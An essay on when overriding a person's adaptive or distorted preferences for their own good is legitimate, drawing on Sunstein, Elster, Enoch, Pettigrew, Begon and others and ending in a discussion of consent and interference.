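# When It Is Legitimate to Override Distorted Preferences for a Person's Own Good

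## Paternalism, adaptive preferences and four conditions for compulsion

Most employees have no vote on who manages them, and many show no wish for one. In *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of workers who show no interest in running their workplace because they never thought it possible. Suppose a legislature considers a law that would let them run it, or a stricter law that would require them to. Opponents will object that the workers never asked for this, and supporters will answer that people seldom ask for what seems out of reach. Both may be right, which leaves open how much a preference should count when a lack of alternatives produced it, and whether anyone may override it for the person's own good.

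Acting against people's wishes for their own good is paternalism, and governments practise it routinely. They make employees pay into pensions, make motorcyclists wear helmets, and close beaches to swimmers when no lifeguard is on duty. Doctors and families do it too, when they withhold a diagnosis or hide the sleeping pills. Philosophers have long argued about when it is legitimate. Preferences like those of the workers make the argument harder, because the usual reason for leaving people alone is that they know what they want.

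### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic towards someone when it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy (roughly, the capacity to run one's own life), when the person has not consented to it, and when the only reason for it is a belief that it will make the person better off or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Lack of consent is slightly broader than opposition, since someone who does not know about an interference can neither consent to it nor oppose it. But the difficult cases are those in which the person objects, and in its plain sense paternalism is interference with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good.

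Under this definition, a helmet law passed purely to keep down public hospital bills is not paternalistic. Nor is a law that lets workers elect their managers paternalistic towards the workers, since they are free to ignore the ballot and only the owners lose some liberty. Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as "impure" paternalism, because it restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who have accepted the risk, and so binds more people than it protects. A ban on ordinary, owner-run firms would have the same structure if its purpose were the good of the workers. It would bind employers directly, and it would take away the job that a contented employee would have picked.

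The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds, without exception, that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. Dworkin's article *Paternalism*, which is much older than the encyclopedia entry of the same name, finds two kinds of argument behind this rule, one from consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin points out that the argument from consequences can support only a presumption against interference, because even if people are usually the best judges of their own interests, sometimes they are not. The argument from free choice also allows exceptions. Mill himself would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that the rule exists to protect. The two arguments therefore support a strong presumption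 rather than an absolute ban, and anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so.

Mill gives the example of someone about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, with no time for a warning. He argues that the onlooker may seize the walker without any real infringement of liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river". But if harm is only a risk and not a certainty, Mill says the onlooker may only warn the walker, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

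Soft paternalism generalises the bridge case. It permits interference only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary or competent. This includes holding people back long enough to find out whether they know what they are doing. Once it is clear that the walker knows the bridge is unsafe and means to cross anyway, a soft paternalist allows it, while a hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to prevent it. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, calls the soft form "morally uncontroversial" and the hard form very controversial, and distinguishes them by whether the conduct is "substantially voluntary". Much therefore depends on whether the workers' choice counts as voluntary enough. They are not drunk, deceived or under age, but they have never weighed the alternative they appear to be turning down.

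Some writers also call soft paternalism "weak" and hard paternalism "strong", which can be confusing because Dworkin uses "weak" and "strong" for a separate distinction, between correcting people's means and correcting their ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but still doesn't buckle up, a law that compels seat belt use corrects the driver's means. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in their hair to a lower risk of death, a helmet law overrides the rider's ends. Dworkin also compares someone who jumps from a window because he believes he will float gently down with someone who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A paternalist who corrects only means may restrain the first person but not the second.

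The distinction is less clear when people's ends are unsettled. Most people want both to live long and to enjoy themselves, and few have decided how much of one they would give up for the other. An official who bans a pleasure in the name of people's "own ends" may have made that decision for them. Still, the distinction separates the 1986 argument from the work for which Sunstein later became best known. With the economist Richard Thaler, he came to defend nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards goals they already have. One example is a pension scheme that enrols people unless they opt out. The workers, by contrast, have made no mistake about how to get something they want, and a reformer would be trying to change what they want.

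### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the idea of a preference shaped by a lack of options its current form in *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983). He built it on La Fontaine's fable of a fox who sees ripe grapes, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining. In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), Elster uses the fable to raise a problem for the version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies what people want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks them sour. But he thinks them sour because he is convinced that he will go without them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his opinion.

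Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person has because the preferred option was available and others were not. The fox is a slightly imperfect example. In a preface to the later edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton remarks that the fox has acquired a false belief about the grapes, when he could simply have stopped wanting them without making a factual error. The workers are closer to this second case, because they do not want self-management but need not have any false beliefs about what it would be like.

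Holton finds two objections in Elster to satisfying whatever preferences people have. First, if preferences adapt without limit, every policy ends up satisfying them, so the instruction to satisfy them rules nothing out. Second, it seems plain that the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, would have been better off with them, however well he coped without. A utilitarian can answer the second objection by measuring how much the fox would have enjoyed the grapes. That reply works, but it gives up the idea that the fox's own ranking settles what is good for him, which was the appeal of going by preferences.

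Let *a* be a job in an ordinary firm and *b* a job in a firm that its workers run. Suppose a worker who is offered only *a* ranks *a* above *b*. The ranking is adaptive if the absence of *b* explains it. The natural sign of this is that the worker would have ranked the two differently if *b* had also been on offer. This sign is imperfect because long habit may make the worker still prefer *a* years after *b* becomes available, and novelty may make *b* more attractive for a while. It also concerns what would have happened, so nobody can observe it in what the worker does now.

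### Two things that look like adaptation

People can also adjust their wants to their circumstances on purpose. Elster calls this character planning, and he does not object to a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to stop craving what cannot be had. In the fox's case, what Elster calls a drive changed his wants "behind his back". Adaptation of this kind also tends to downgrade the unavailable option, often further than the situation requires, while character planning tends to upgrade the available one and can fit wants exactly to what is possible.

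These are only tendencies, and the boundary has proved hard to state. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster and is satisfied with none of them. In the first, adaptation is a purely causal process and character planning is a deliberate strategy, but deliberate strategies also have causes. In the second, adaptation is distinguished by being unconscious, but so are hunger and sleepiness, and nobody thinks that eating when hungry is a failure of autonomy. In the third and most promising version, drives shape preferences in adaptation, while "meta-preferences", or preferences about what to prefer, shape them in planning. Colburn challenges this version with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wants.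 If the higher want overrides the lower one, the result counts as character planning, though it looks much more like a further effect of her oppression. Colburn himself proposes that adaptation works through influences necessarily hidden from the person. The next section compares this with rival accounts of distortion.

Some cases are clear even without an agreed boundary. Suppose a worker once wanted a say in the firm, saw that there was no way to get one, and decided to put the energy into a choir instead. This worker made a choice about how to live and can explain what happened and why, whereas a worker who never considered the matter made no such choice.

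The other lookalike is simpler, and people probably mistake it for adaptation more often. Someone may very much want to work in a self-managed firm but take an ordinary job because the rent is due. Their preference hasn't adapted. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader calls it "psychologizing the structural" when an observer mistakes making the best of a bad situation for an all-things-considered preference. An observer can infer from people's choices only how they rank the options they have.

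The difference between adaptive preferences and forced trade-offs affects what a government should do. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, considers a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter, and argues that paradigm cases of forced trade-off should not count as adaptive preferences. (The example goes beyond paternalism because it also involves the daughter's interests, but the point about the mother's preferences stands.) It adds that forced trade-offs call for different interventions, and that treating them as adaptation risks "testimonial injustice", which means giving people's word less credit than it deserves. The worker with rent to pay needs another employer to apply to, so a programme to awaken an interest in industrial democracy would be useless and rather insulting.

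So three employees at the same company may look alike from the outside, because none of them asks for a vote, but have different reasons for not asking. The idea never occurred to the first, the second thought about it and decided to care about other things, and the third doesn't ask because no firm offers one.

*What Do Americans Want from (Private) Government?*, by Mazumder and Yan, offers some evidence on how common this lack of interest is. It reports a conjoint experiment in which a nationally representative sample of Americans judged invented firms. The researchers randomly varied the firms' features, including pay, benefits, employee share ownership, worker seats on the board and the direct election of managers by staff, to isolate how much each one mattered. Respondents preferred the more democratic workplaces. This may correct Sunstein's example, if workers were never as indifferent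 as their silence suggested, or confirm it, if their interest emerged once someone presented the option. The experiment cannot decide between these readings, and respondents had nothing at stake in choosing among imaginary employers. On either reading, though, the result gives little support for compulsion. If describing the option is enough to bring out the wish, people should be offered the real thing before anyone is forced to take it.

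### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein's argument also begins there. Suppose the law and the market together leave workers with no prospect of running a firm, and someone defends this arrangement by saying that it suits the workers, who want nothing else. If the arrangement produced their contentment, the defence is circular. Sunstein concludes that preferences produced by a lack of options cannot by themselves justify that lack.

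The argument removes only one consideration in favour of the status quo, the workers' contentment with it. It does not address other reasons, such as the possibility that self-managed firms might be inefficient or that owners might have a right to run what they own. Nor does it establish that the workers secretly want control or would be better off with it. Concluding that they are really discontented requires a further premise.

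The mildest remedy is to open the option. A statute might, say, give employees the right to elect some of the directors wherever enough of them ask for it. A worker who still prefers the old arrangement can keep it, and that preference now carries more weight, because the worker holds it with an alternative in view. Other milder remedies, such as information, a default that people can change or a period of delay, also leave the choice with the person. Compulsion does not. It makes an option unavoidable, or its alternatives unavailable, whatever the person wants. Sunstein thinks it should be "quite rare", and he sets four conditions for it:

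1. The distortion is certain. (*How a distortion can be established* tests this condition.)
2. Milder measures are unworkable. (*When milder remedies have failed* tests it, with school desegregation as a leading case.)
3. The preference can change quickly. (The evidence in *When milder remedies have failed* and in *Whether later endorsement justifies compulsion* bears on this.)
4. The people compelled will be glad of it in the end. (*Whether later endorsement justifies compulsion* tests this.)

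Two of these conditions have a precedent in Mill's bridge example, where he also requires certainty and allows force only when a warning is not feasible. But Mill requires certainty about the danger. Everyone can agree on what a collapsed bridge is, and an onlooker can be sure about the timbers without knowing how the walker came to want to cross. Sunstein requires certainty about how a state of mind came about, which is much harder to establish.

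The conditions on speed and eventual gladness have no counterpart in the bridge case because the walker already has the desire that justifies the onlooker's intervention, namely not to drown. The workers have no existing desire for self-management to which a legislator could appeal, so the justification has to rest on a desire they form later. The speed condition requires that desire to form soon. If attitudes take forty years to change, many of those who bear the compulsion will never see the benefit, and their children will be the ones who are glad. The gladness condition requires that the change in attitude does eventually happen. However, people who adapt to going without something, as the fox did with the grapes, might adapt just as readily to having it forced on them, and their gladness would then prove as little as their earlier lack of desire did.

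The conditions are also in tension. The more thoroughly a lack of options has shaped people's preferences, the less likely information and new options are to change them, and so the stronger the case that milder measures won't work. But preferences that deep are also unlikely to change quickly. Compulsion fits best where a preference seems fixed but changes almost at once under pressure. This combination is unusual but possible, since people sometimes keep to a practice mainly because everyone around them does.

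The four conditions are also harder to meet together than separately. An official who is 90 percent sure of each, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 66 percent sure that all four hold. Sunstein sets a still higher bar for the distortion, which must be certain. "Quite rare" therefore looks like a fair description of the cases that would pass. The workers' case would fail, because nobody can be certain that their indifference is adaptive and because opening the option to them is perfectly workable.

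### Whether this is still paternalism

Sunstein holds that one can accept interference of this kind without accepting paternalism as a general ground for law. This is right if the emphasis is on "general". Someone who allows force in four narrow circumstances has not agreed that the state may intervene whenever it would do people good, just as someone who approves of the onlooker at the bridge has not agreed to a ban on mountaineering.

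It is much harder to maintain that the interference is not paternalistic at all. A law that compels workers to help govern their firm meets two of the three conditions in Dworkin's definition, because it interferes with the liberty of a worker who would rather go home at five and does so without that worker's consent. If the reason for the law is that workers will lead fuller or freer lives under it, it also meets the third, since Dworkin's wording covers a person's values and interests, not just health or money.

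A supporter could offer a different reason, for instance that owners hold their power unjustly, or that people who govern themselves at work make better citizens. A law that really rested on such grounds would not be paternalistic under Dworkin's definition, which requires the person's own good to be the only reason. But then it is hard to see why the law should have to meet the fourth condition, that the people compelled will later be glad of it. A law against assault can be justified even if assailants will never be glad of it. A supporter could keep gladness as an extra safeguard, a courtesy to those who bear the burden, but it makes most sense as a requirement if the law is justified by the good of the person compelled.

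The remaining defence is that an adaptive preference is not fully the worker's own, so overriding it is only soft paternalism, which hardly anyone opposes. This may be right for some preferences, but as a general argument it would justify too much. Everyone's wants, including legislators', are shaped partly by what was available where they grew up. If a narrow set of options were enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does, and Mill's presumption would protect almost nobody. The defence therefore requires a way to distinguish origins that discredit a preference from those that merely explain it.

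## What makes a preference distorted

A preference is distorted if its origin gives some reason to doubt its authority. Such origins include a lack of options, manipulation, addiction and error. Philosophers disagree about which origins discredit a preference and why, and they argue mostly by testing each other's accounts against examples.

The standard hard case is a young woman who grows up in a very conservative community where wives often go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same, and prefers it that way. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) uses her case to ask what makes a preference someone's own. He distinguishes two values that are usually both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter that concerns oneself, and nonalienation is living by one's own values and commitments. The woman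 is sovereign over her meals because she decides what she eats, but she seems to lack nonalienation. Her choice has an autonomy deficit, which is the degree to which a choice fails to be the person's own.

Enoch also describes a teenager who most wants to compose music, learns that she has no great talent for it, and goes into philosophy instead. Her preferences have adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, even if she could have been a great composer. The woman who goes hungry might likewise be making a forced trade-off, if her husband would throw her out for eating her share. In the difficult version, she would rather go hungry even if eating properly had no bad consequences for her.

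### Causes that have to stay hidden

Elster held that adaptation happens without the person's knowledge, but harmless changes in preference often happen that way too. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, objects to treating every desire as suspect if the person unconsciously adjusted it to reality. Most adults have dropped some childhood ambition, often without knowing why, and people don't usually think less of their careers for it.

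Colburn's narrower test is whether the preference could survive the person finding out where it came from. He calls an influence covert if it has to stay hidden to work. Once people learn of it, it can no longer explain their commitment, so they must either find an independent reason for the preference or give it up.

Jessica Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020), describes a case that suits this test. A woman who once wanted to be a scientist discovers that she lost interest because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She does not believe that women are unsuited to science, so the teacher's influence cannot be her reason for staying away from it. If she had discovered that she gave up because she lacked talent, she could have accepted that as a reason and carried on with her life.

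The test is harder to apply when people are only partly aware of the cause. Begon imagines a disabled person who learns in therapy that stigma put them off university, pushes the thought aside, and keeps insisting they never wanted to go. Begon still counts the influence as hidden, because the person has not really taken it in. That seems right, but it means an observer cannot determine whether an influence is hidden by telling people about it and watching whether they change their minds.

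Enoch instead faults the fox's reason for no longer wanting the grapes. Reasons for wanting something normally concern the thing itself, but the fox's reason concerns the wanting, since it is painful to go on wanting grapes he can't have. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered money for the belief. The money may make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about the stars. A preference formed this way is therefore irrational in one respect, though adapting may still be a very good idea overall and may help people living under oppression survive. Enoch denies that a preference is any less one's own because it came from sour-grapes reasoning.

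Colburn's test has more serious trouble with people who would accept the cause of their preference. Suppose the sexist teacher did his work so well that the former student, on learning what he did, says he was right because science is not for women. The woman who goes hungry might likewise learn that she wants less food because her community taught girls to put men first, and answer that it taught her well. Both preferences pass the test because the conditioning was so thorough that it no longer has to stay hidden to work.

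### Inner conflict

Another approach is to look for a conflict within the person. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An addict may want the drug and also want to be rid of the craving. When the craving wins, it is natural to think that it was not fully the addict's own. This account is appealing because it relies on the addict's own view of the craving. An observer needs evidence that the addict rejects it, but does not need to decide whether drugs are bad.

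But many adaptive preferences involve no such conflict. The teenager may be happy to have become someone who prefers philosophy. A fox who still wants the grapes may wish he didn't, in which case adapting resolves his inner conflict.

The woman who goes hungry is a worse problem for Frankfurt's account. Suppose she identifies completely with her preference, and none of her higher-order desires conflict with it. Enoch thinks this makes her less autonomous, but on Frankfurt's account her autonomy is intact. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, explains how such harmony can come about. A gay man in a strict religious community comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. But the community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being a man who prefers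 women, and his preferences at each higher level adapt in the same way.

Enoch argues that deep oppression of this kind undermines every account that relies only on something inside the person. This includes accounts based on whether people would endorse a preference after reflecting on how they came by it, since oppression can shape the standards they reflect with. A defender of the inner-conflict test could accept this and say that if nothing in the woman objects, she has no self left whose autonomy the preference could violate. Enoch finds this conclusion depressing because it would mark oppression's "absolute victory", and would accept it only if every alternative failed. That is a reason to keep looking for a better account, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

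### Bad content

Nussbaum holds, roughly, that a preference to starve is distorted because starving is bad. She judges preferences against a list of central capabilities, which are what people need to be able to do and be to live decently. As Begon reads her, whether a preference is reliable does not depend on whether the person has thought it through. A woman's wish for economic independence is reliable even if she has never reflected on it, unlike a carefully considered preference for staying with a violent partner.

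Nussbaum describes women who put up with bad living conditions until a consciousness-raising programme reached them. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their protest fits her view that their earlier acceptance was a poor basis for policy, but it also fits the view that they had always wanted clean water and had only then learned how they might get it.

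In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in circumstances unfavourable to flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change if they examined it and lived in better circumstances. The first criterion, which concerns content, excludes an oppressed woman's taste for pineapple over mango, and the second excludes the risky hobby of a climber who grew up in comfort. Khader does not require the person to be irrational or unaware of anything. Oddly, the third criterion excludes preferences that are too deeply rooted, since a woman's preference would not count as adaptive if nobody believed she would ever change her mind, however good her circumstances became.

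Enoch gives three objections to resting an autonomy deficit on content:

1. Someone might use unjust means to turn a person's bad preference into a good one. The new preference has excellent content, but it seems no more the person's own than a bad one implanted in the same way.
2. Any content can be autonomous in some setting. A woman might go hungry for her husband in a place where nobody expects it of wives, out of a love that she fully identifies with. She may be unwise, but she is running her own life.
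3. The examples get their force from their settings. People find the original case disturbing because the community is patriarchal, which suggests that the history of the preference is what troubles them.

All three count against an account based only on a preference's content. Khader can better answer the second and third, because her definition includes the conditions in which a preference formed. The first is still a problem for her, because she never questions a preference for something good. This matters for compulsion, because its supporters usually hope to leave people with better preferences than they had before.

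### Unjust history

If a preference's content can't explain what makes it distorted, its history might. Some philosophers have tried to list the kinds of history that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, without making any moral judgement. Enoch doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation in morally neutral terms. He also points out that a list doesn't explain why those items belong on it, and that the woman who goes hungry need not have been coerced or manipulated.

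His own proposal is explicitly moral. A preference has an autonomy deficit if it was shaped in the appropriate way by unjust conditions, meaning conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements. The woman's preference has this deficit because a social order that routinely wrongs her produced it. If she endorses it wholeheartedly, that may only show how deep the oppression goes. The fox's preference has no such deficit, since nobody wronged him by growing grapes out of his reach. If someone had taken away grapes he was entitled to, the same preference would have had a deficit.

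The words "in the appropriate way" are meant to exclude some preferences that injustice helped cause. Suppose a kidnapper holds someone for years in a room with little besides a piano. The captive comes to love playing, and still loves it after release. A grave injustice helped cause this preference, but that does not seem to make the pianist's love of music any less authentic. Enoch explains that, to count as distorted, a preference has to be sensitive to the injustice as an injustice, whereas the wrongness of the kidnapping has nothing to do with the piano. He admits that this is not fully clear, and falls back on the thought that "we know a deviant causal chain when we see it".

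Autonomy deficits come in degrees. Under Enoch's criterion, their size can vary with how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played, relative to other causes, in producing the preference. A mild injustice that was the main cause and a terrible one that contributed only slightly may both leave a small deficit. Enoch gives no rule for combining the two factors, so the criterion can rank some cases but not all.

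People can also make such a preference their own. Enoch suggests that this may require them to understand why the preference was defective and then endorse it. The motives behind the endorsement must be free of the same defect, or the woman's wholehearted approval would be enough to make the preference her own. A woman who left her community, lived for some years among people who ate equally, and then deliberately resumed her old sacrifices would have a much better claim that the choice was hers.

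On Enoch's account, autonomy deficits can come from inner conflict as well as injustice, and perhaps also from false belief. Enoch mentions a low-paid Walmart employee who bases his politics on the belief that anyone can get rich in America, though no one in his family has ever been to college. The employee's political preferences may not be adaptive in any interesting sense, but they rest on a mistake, and others may have had an interest in him making that mistake.

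The criterion depends on a full theory of justice. On a demanding theory, most people have suffered some injustice that affected what they want, so most preferences would be less than fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this, says that autonomy is a matter of degree, and blames politics for the shortfall. That reply may be acceptable in philosophy, but in practice two officials with different theories of justice would find distortion in different people, and each would tend to find it in those who disagreed with them.

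The argument also rests heavily on intuition, as Enoch acknowledges. He hopes readers will share his sense that the woman is a pawn in someone else's game. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, found that people presented with the case of a woman who endures domestic violence often attributed adaptive attitudes to her, but tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. Respondents may have thought that staying was the best of her bad options, which would make her case different from that of the woman who would go hungry even if she could eat without bad consequences. The finding is still a reason not to assume that everyone will share a philosopher's judgment that a preference is deficient.

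### Two objections from Pettigrew

Pettigrew agrees with Enoch that content alone doesn't determine whether a preference is distorted, but offers a counterexample to Enoch's criterion. A gay man in a severely homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone. He can't stop police intimidation or street attacks by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time, the collective work becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning. If he were now offered the chance to end the homophobia alone, he would decline and do it with his friends instead. His preference is adaptive, and oppression produced it. Pettigrew still hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous, and that hesitation seems right.

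A second hypothetical case supports the same conclusion. A society believes men are born wise and so never corrects boys, but it gives girls ordinary discipline because it thinks less of them. The women adapt to this unjust upbringing and end up with better values than the men. Those values hardly seem less their own because they came from adapting to injustice.

Enoch could answer that the activist has made his preference his own, since he knows how he came by it and values it anyway. Enoch could also compare him with the pianist. The activist might have learned from a flood that some troubles are too big for one person, so the wrongness of what he faced seems incidental to what he learned. Both replies are plausible, but they rely on the vaguest parts of Enoch's account.

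Pettigrew also objects that the account threatens to be circular. In his example, the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward looking after oneself. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred. Neither attitude is unreasonable, and everyone ends up in a role that suits them. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are distorted. But according to Enoch, whether they are distorted depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks the question may therefore have no answer, rather than one that is merely hard to discover.

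This objection has less force when a society wrongs people in ways that have nothing to do with their preferences. If a rule bars women from other careers, a woman who wants one has a complaint however other women feel, and the rule closes the same careers to women who are content without them. Enoch also says that the injustice must not consist in the assault on autonomy that it is supposed to explain. The argument is circular only where the shaping of people's wants is the only possible injustice. That isn't true of the woman who goes hungry, but it may well be true of the employees who never thought of running their firm, because reformers and their opponents dispute whether an ordinary firm wrongs its staff by giving them no vote.

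### How the preference formed

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Pettigrew asks why only some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can ground effective consent, the kind that releases other people from their duties. He answers that whether a preference can do this depends on the precise mechanism by which it formed.

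In one case, a host offers a visitor an ornament. The host always wants others to have what they want, because a bullying family punished every sign of self-interest. Actually wanting what the family demanded was safer than pretending to, since someone who only pretends may slip up. In another case, a patient agrees to a very risky operation because films, schools and parents have all taught the patient that only a productive life has value. It seems wrong to take the ornament, and the surgeon also seems to act badly by operating, even though both people sincerely hold and endorse their preferences and neither preference is objectionable in itself.

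Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children. Society punishes childless people in many ways, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt gives in and has a child. Raising the child changes how Holt sees the work of a parent. Holt once found imaginative play dull and repetitive but now sees it as part of forming a bond, and sees correcting a child less as bossing and more as helping someone find out who they are. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, even though injustice led to the preference behind it.

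He argues that the difference is how much room each mechanism leaves for free agency. A threat leaves the host little room to decide what to want. The patient has room to think but lacks the resources to do it well, such as access to other ideas about what makes a life worth living. Holt came to value parenthood by paying attention to it, and attention leaves a person able to judge what they see. The proposal also explains the activist and the pianist, if each came to value an activity by doing it and finding out what it was like.

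Close attention does not guarantee that a preference is undistorted, though. Holt cannot return the child, and regretting parenthood would be painful, so Holt has the same sort of motive that the fox had for revising his opinion of the grapes. A hostage who grows fond of a captor has also paid close attention. Pettigrew can reply that attention supports consent only when people remain free to make up their own minds, and his wording suggests as much. But then we need to know whether someone who came to like a thing after a long time with it could have gone on disliking it. This may be hard to tell, because a parent who discovered the value of children may look just like one who needed to believe in it.

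The proposal also applies to fewer cases than Colburn's test. Pettigrew limits it to unjust pressure from society and leaves open how to treat pressure that is natural or just, so it does not settle whether the fox's preference is distorted.

### Whether adaptation matters at all

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that being adaptive does not in itself affect how much a preference should count. The examples support this. The teenager, the activist and Holt all came to want what their circumstances made available, and their preferences seem respectable. If a manipulative preacher had instead taught the woman to go hungry, while she could see plenty of other ways to live, her preference would not be adaptive, but it would be no better.

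Enoch need not disagree, since he finds a deficit only in adaptive preferences that injustice produced. But Sunstein's first condition is that the distortion be certain, and anyone who tries to meet it by proving that a lack of options caused a preference would still need one of the accounts above, or another like them, to show that this cause discredits the preference.

Sunstein argues that it is circular to justify the status quo by appealing to preferences that the status quo produced. This argument still holds, because it depends only on a claim about what caused the preferences. Justifying compulsion also requires the claim that the preferences are defective.

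### When outsiders misjudge a sound preference

Disabled people have particular reason to worry about who gets to make that further claim. Begon describes growing evidence that they rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many refuse cures, and many deny that their lives are inherently worse. People without disabilities find this so surprising that some researchers call it the "disability paradox". The theory of adaptive preferences makes this evidence easy to dismiss, by suggesting that disabled people have merely got used to a misfortune.

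The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the theory of adaptive preferences, when misapplied, can entrench existing prejudice. In a passage quoted in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019), she grants that most people think it common sense that being disabled is less good than not being disabled, but adds that most people in the 1950s thought the same about being gay. To dismiss what disabled people say as adaptation, one has to assume that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute.

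Accounts based on content are the most vulnerable to this objection. Barnes argues that if the list of central goods includes physical health and bodily integrity, a disabled life can never be as good as an otherwise similar life without disability, so a preference for it can never be reliable. Begon replies that the list can be made more abstract, so that it includes being able to get about and to enjoy some form of aesthetic experience. Someone who can't walk or hear may have both. This answers much of the objection, although people will still disagree about how abstract the list should be.

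Some of the apparent paradox also comes from confusing how people feel with what they prefer. Enoch cites research, discussed by the philosopher Peter Railton, on patients who wear a colostomy bag. Those who will need one permanently report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than patients who need one temporarily, but they would still prefer to live without it. Only their feelings have adapted, so an outsider who took their happiness for an adaptive preference would be wrong about what they want.

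Barnes suggests looking for a clear disconnect between a preference and the rest of the person's life, including whatever makes them anxious or afraid. Begon considers this test inadequate because it may identify a battered woman's distress but miss someone who has internalized everyday sexism without distress. Plenty of people also feel stress and fear about things they rightly prefer, such as becoming parents.

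Begon's own solution is to ask separately whether a preference is a reliable guide to someone's well-being and whether it is a reliable guide to what justice entitles them to, since it can be one without the other. A deaf person who does not care for music because of influences they would reject may be mistaken about their own interests, but Begon sees no injustice in this if they have other forms of aesthetic experience. A disabled person who avoids a university that makes no provision for them may be judging their interests well, but their choice does not show that the university has treated them fairly. Similarly, when someone faces prejudice from employers and decides to care more about hobbies and friends, Begon calls the preference nonautonomous but rational and places the fault in the circumstances.

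Enoch similarly says that finding a deficit in someone's choice does not insult the person. But his criterion still casts more doubt on the preferences of people whom others have wronged, and disabled people are often among them. Pride in being disabled may be partly a response to discrimination. If so, anyone who applies the criterion has to treat that pride as suspect until someone can show that its holders have made it their own, though the criterion does not call for examining the complacency of people who never faced discrimination. Begon's distinction helps because it lets an observer take an injustice seriously without telling its victims that they are wrong about their own lives.

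The table below applies the criteria to four examples. It assumes that the woman would stand by her community's norms even if she knew how they had affected her. All four examples pass the inner-conflict test, which depends least on an observer's own moral views.

| Example | Hidden cause | Inner conflict | Bad content | Unjust history | Mechanism of formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox who decides the grapes are sour | Distorted | Sound | Sound | Sound, unless someone took grapes that were his | No verdict, since no unjust social pressure is involved |
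| The woman who wholeheartedly goes hungry for her family | Sound | Sound | Distorted | Distorted | Distorted, if fear of punishment or a lack of other ideas produced it |
| The activist who comes to value collective action | Sound | Sound | Sound | Distorted on Pettigrew's reading; sound if he has made it his own | Sound, if he came to value the work by attending to it |
| The employees who never thought of running their firm | Distorted only if they could not accept the cause once they knew it | Sound | Probably sound, since basic flourishing is not at stake | Distorted only if denying them a say wrongs them | Distorted only if unjust pressure kept other ideas from them |

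## Whether a distorted preference is still protected from interference

Even if the woman who goes hungry for her family has a distorted preference, it does not follow that anyone may make her eat. Adults normally have a strong claim to be left alone in such matters, and how a distortion affects that claim depends on why they have it.

Enoch focuses on consent, which can change what other people are allowed to do. For example, a guest who enters a house with the owner's consent is not trespassing. But oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression, and Enoch thinks Mill overlooked this when he discussed Mormon polygamy. Mill condemned the practice but argued that, because the women took part voluntarily, the state should not suppress it. He did not ask how their community had shaped their wishes. Enoch objects that Mill treated the women's consent as settling the matter, though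 Mill may still have been right that the state should not intervene.

### Enoch's argument about interference

The argument has four steps:

1. Consent matters because autonomy matters. People who could not permit or refuse sex, or decide who uses their belongings, would not be running those parts of their own lives.
2. Part of the value of autonomy is nonalienation, or living by one's own values.
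3. When injustice has shaped a preference in the appropriate way, choices based on it do not realise nonalienation, or do so only to a lesser degree.
4. So nonalienation gives other people less reason to leave those choices alone, and perhaps no reason at all.

Suppose the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy lets a friend take her musical instruments, mainly because she has adapted to not being a composer. On Enoch's view, the friend does not steal them, and both she and the friend could complain if the state stopped the gift. But if she gave up music because someone lied to her about her prospects, Enoch thinks her permission may lack its full force, even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie.

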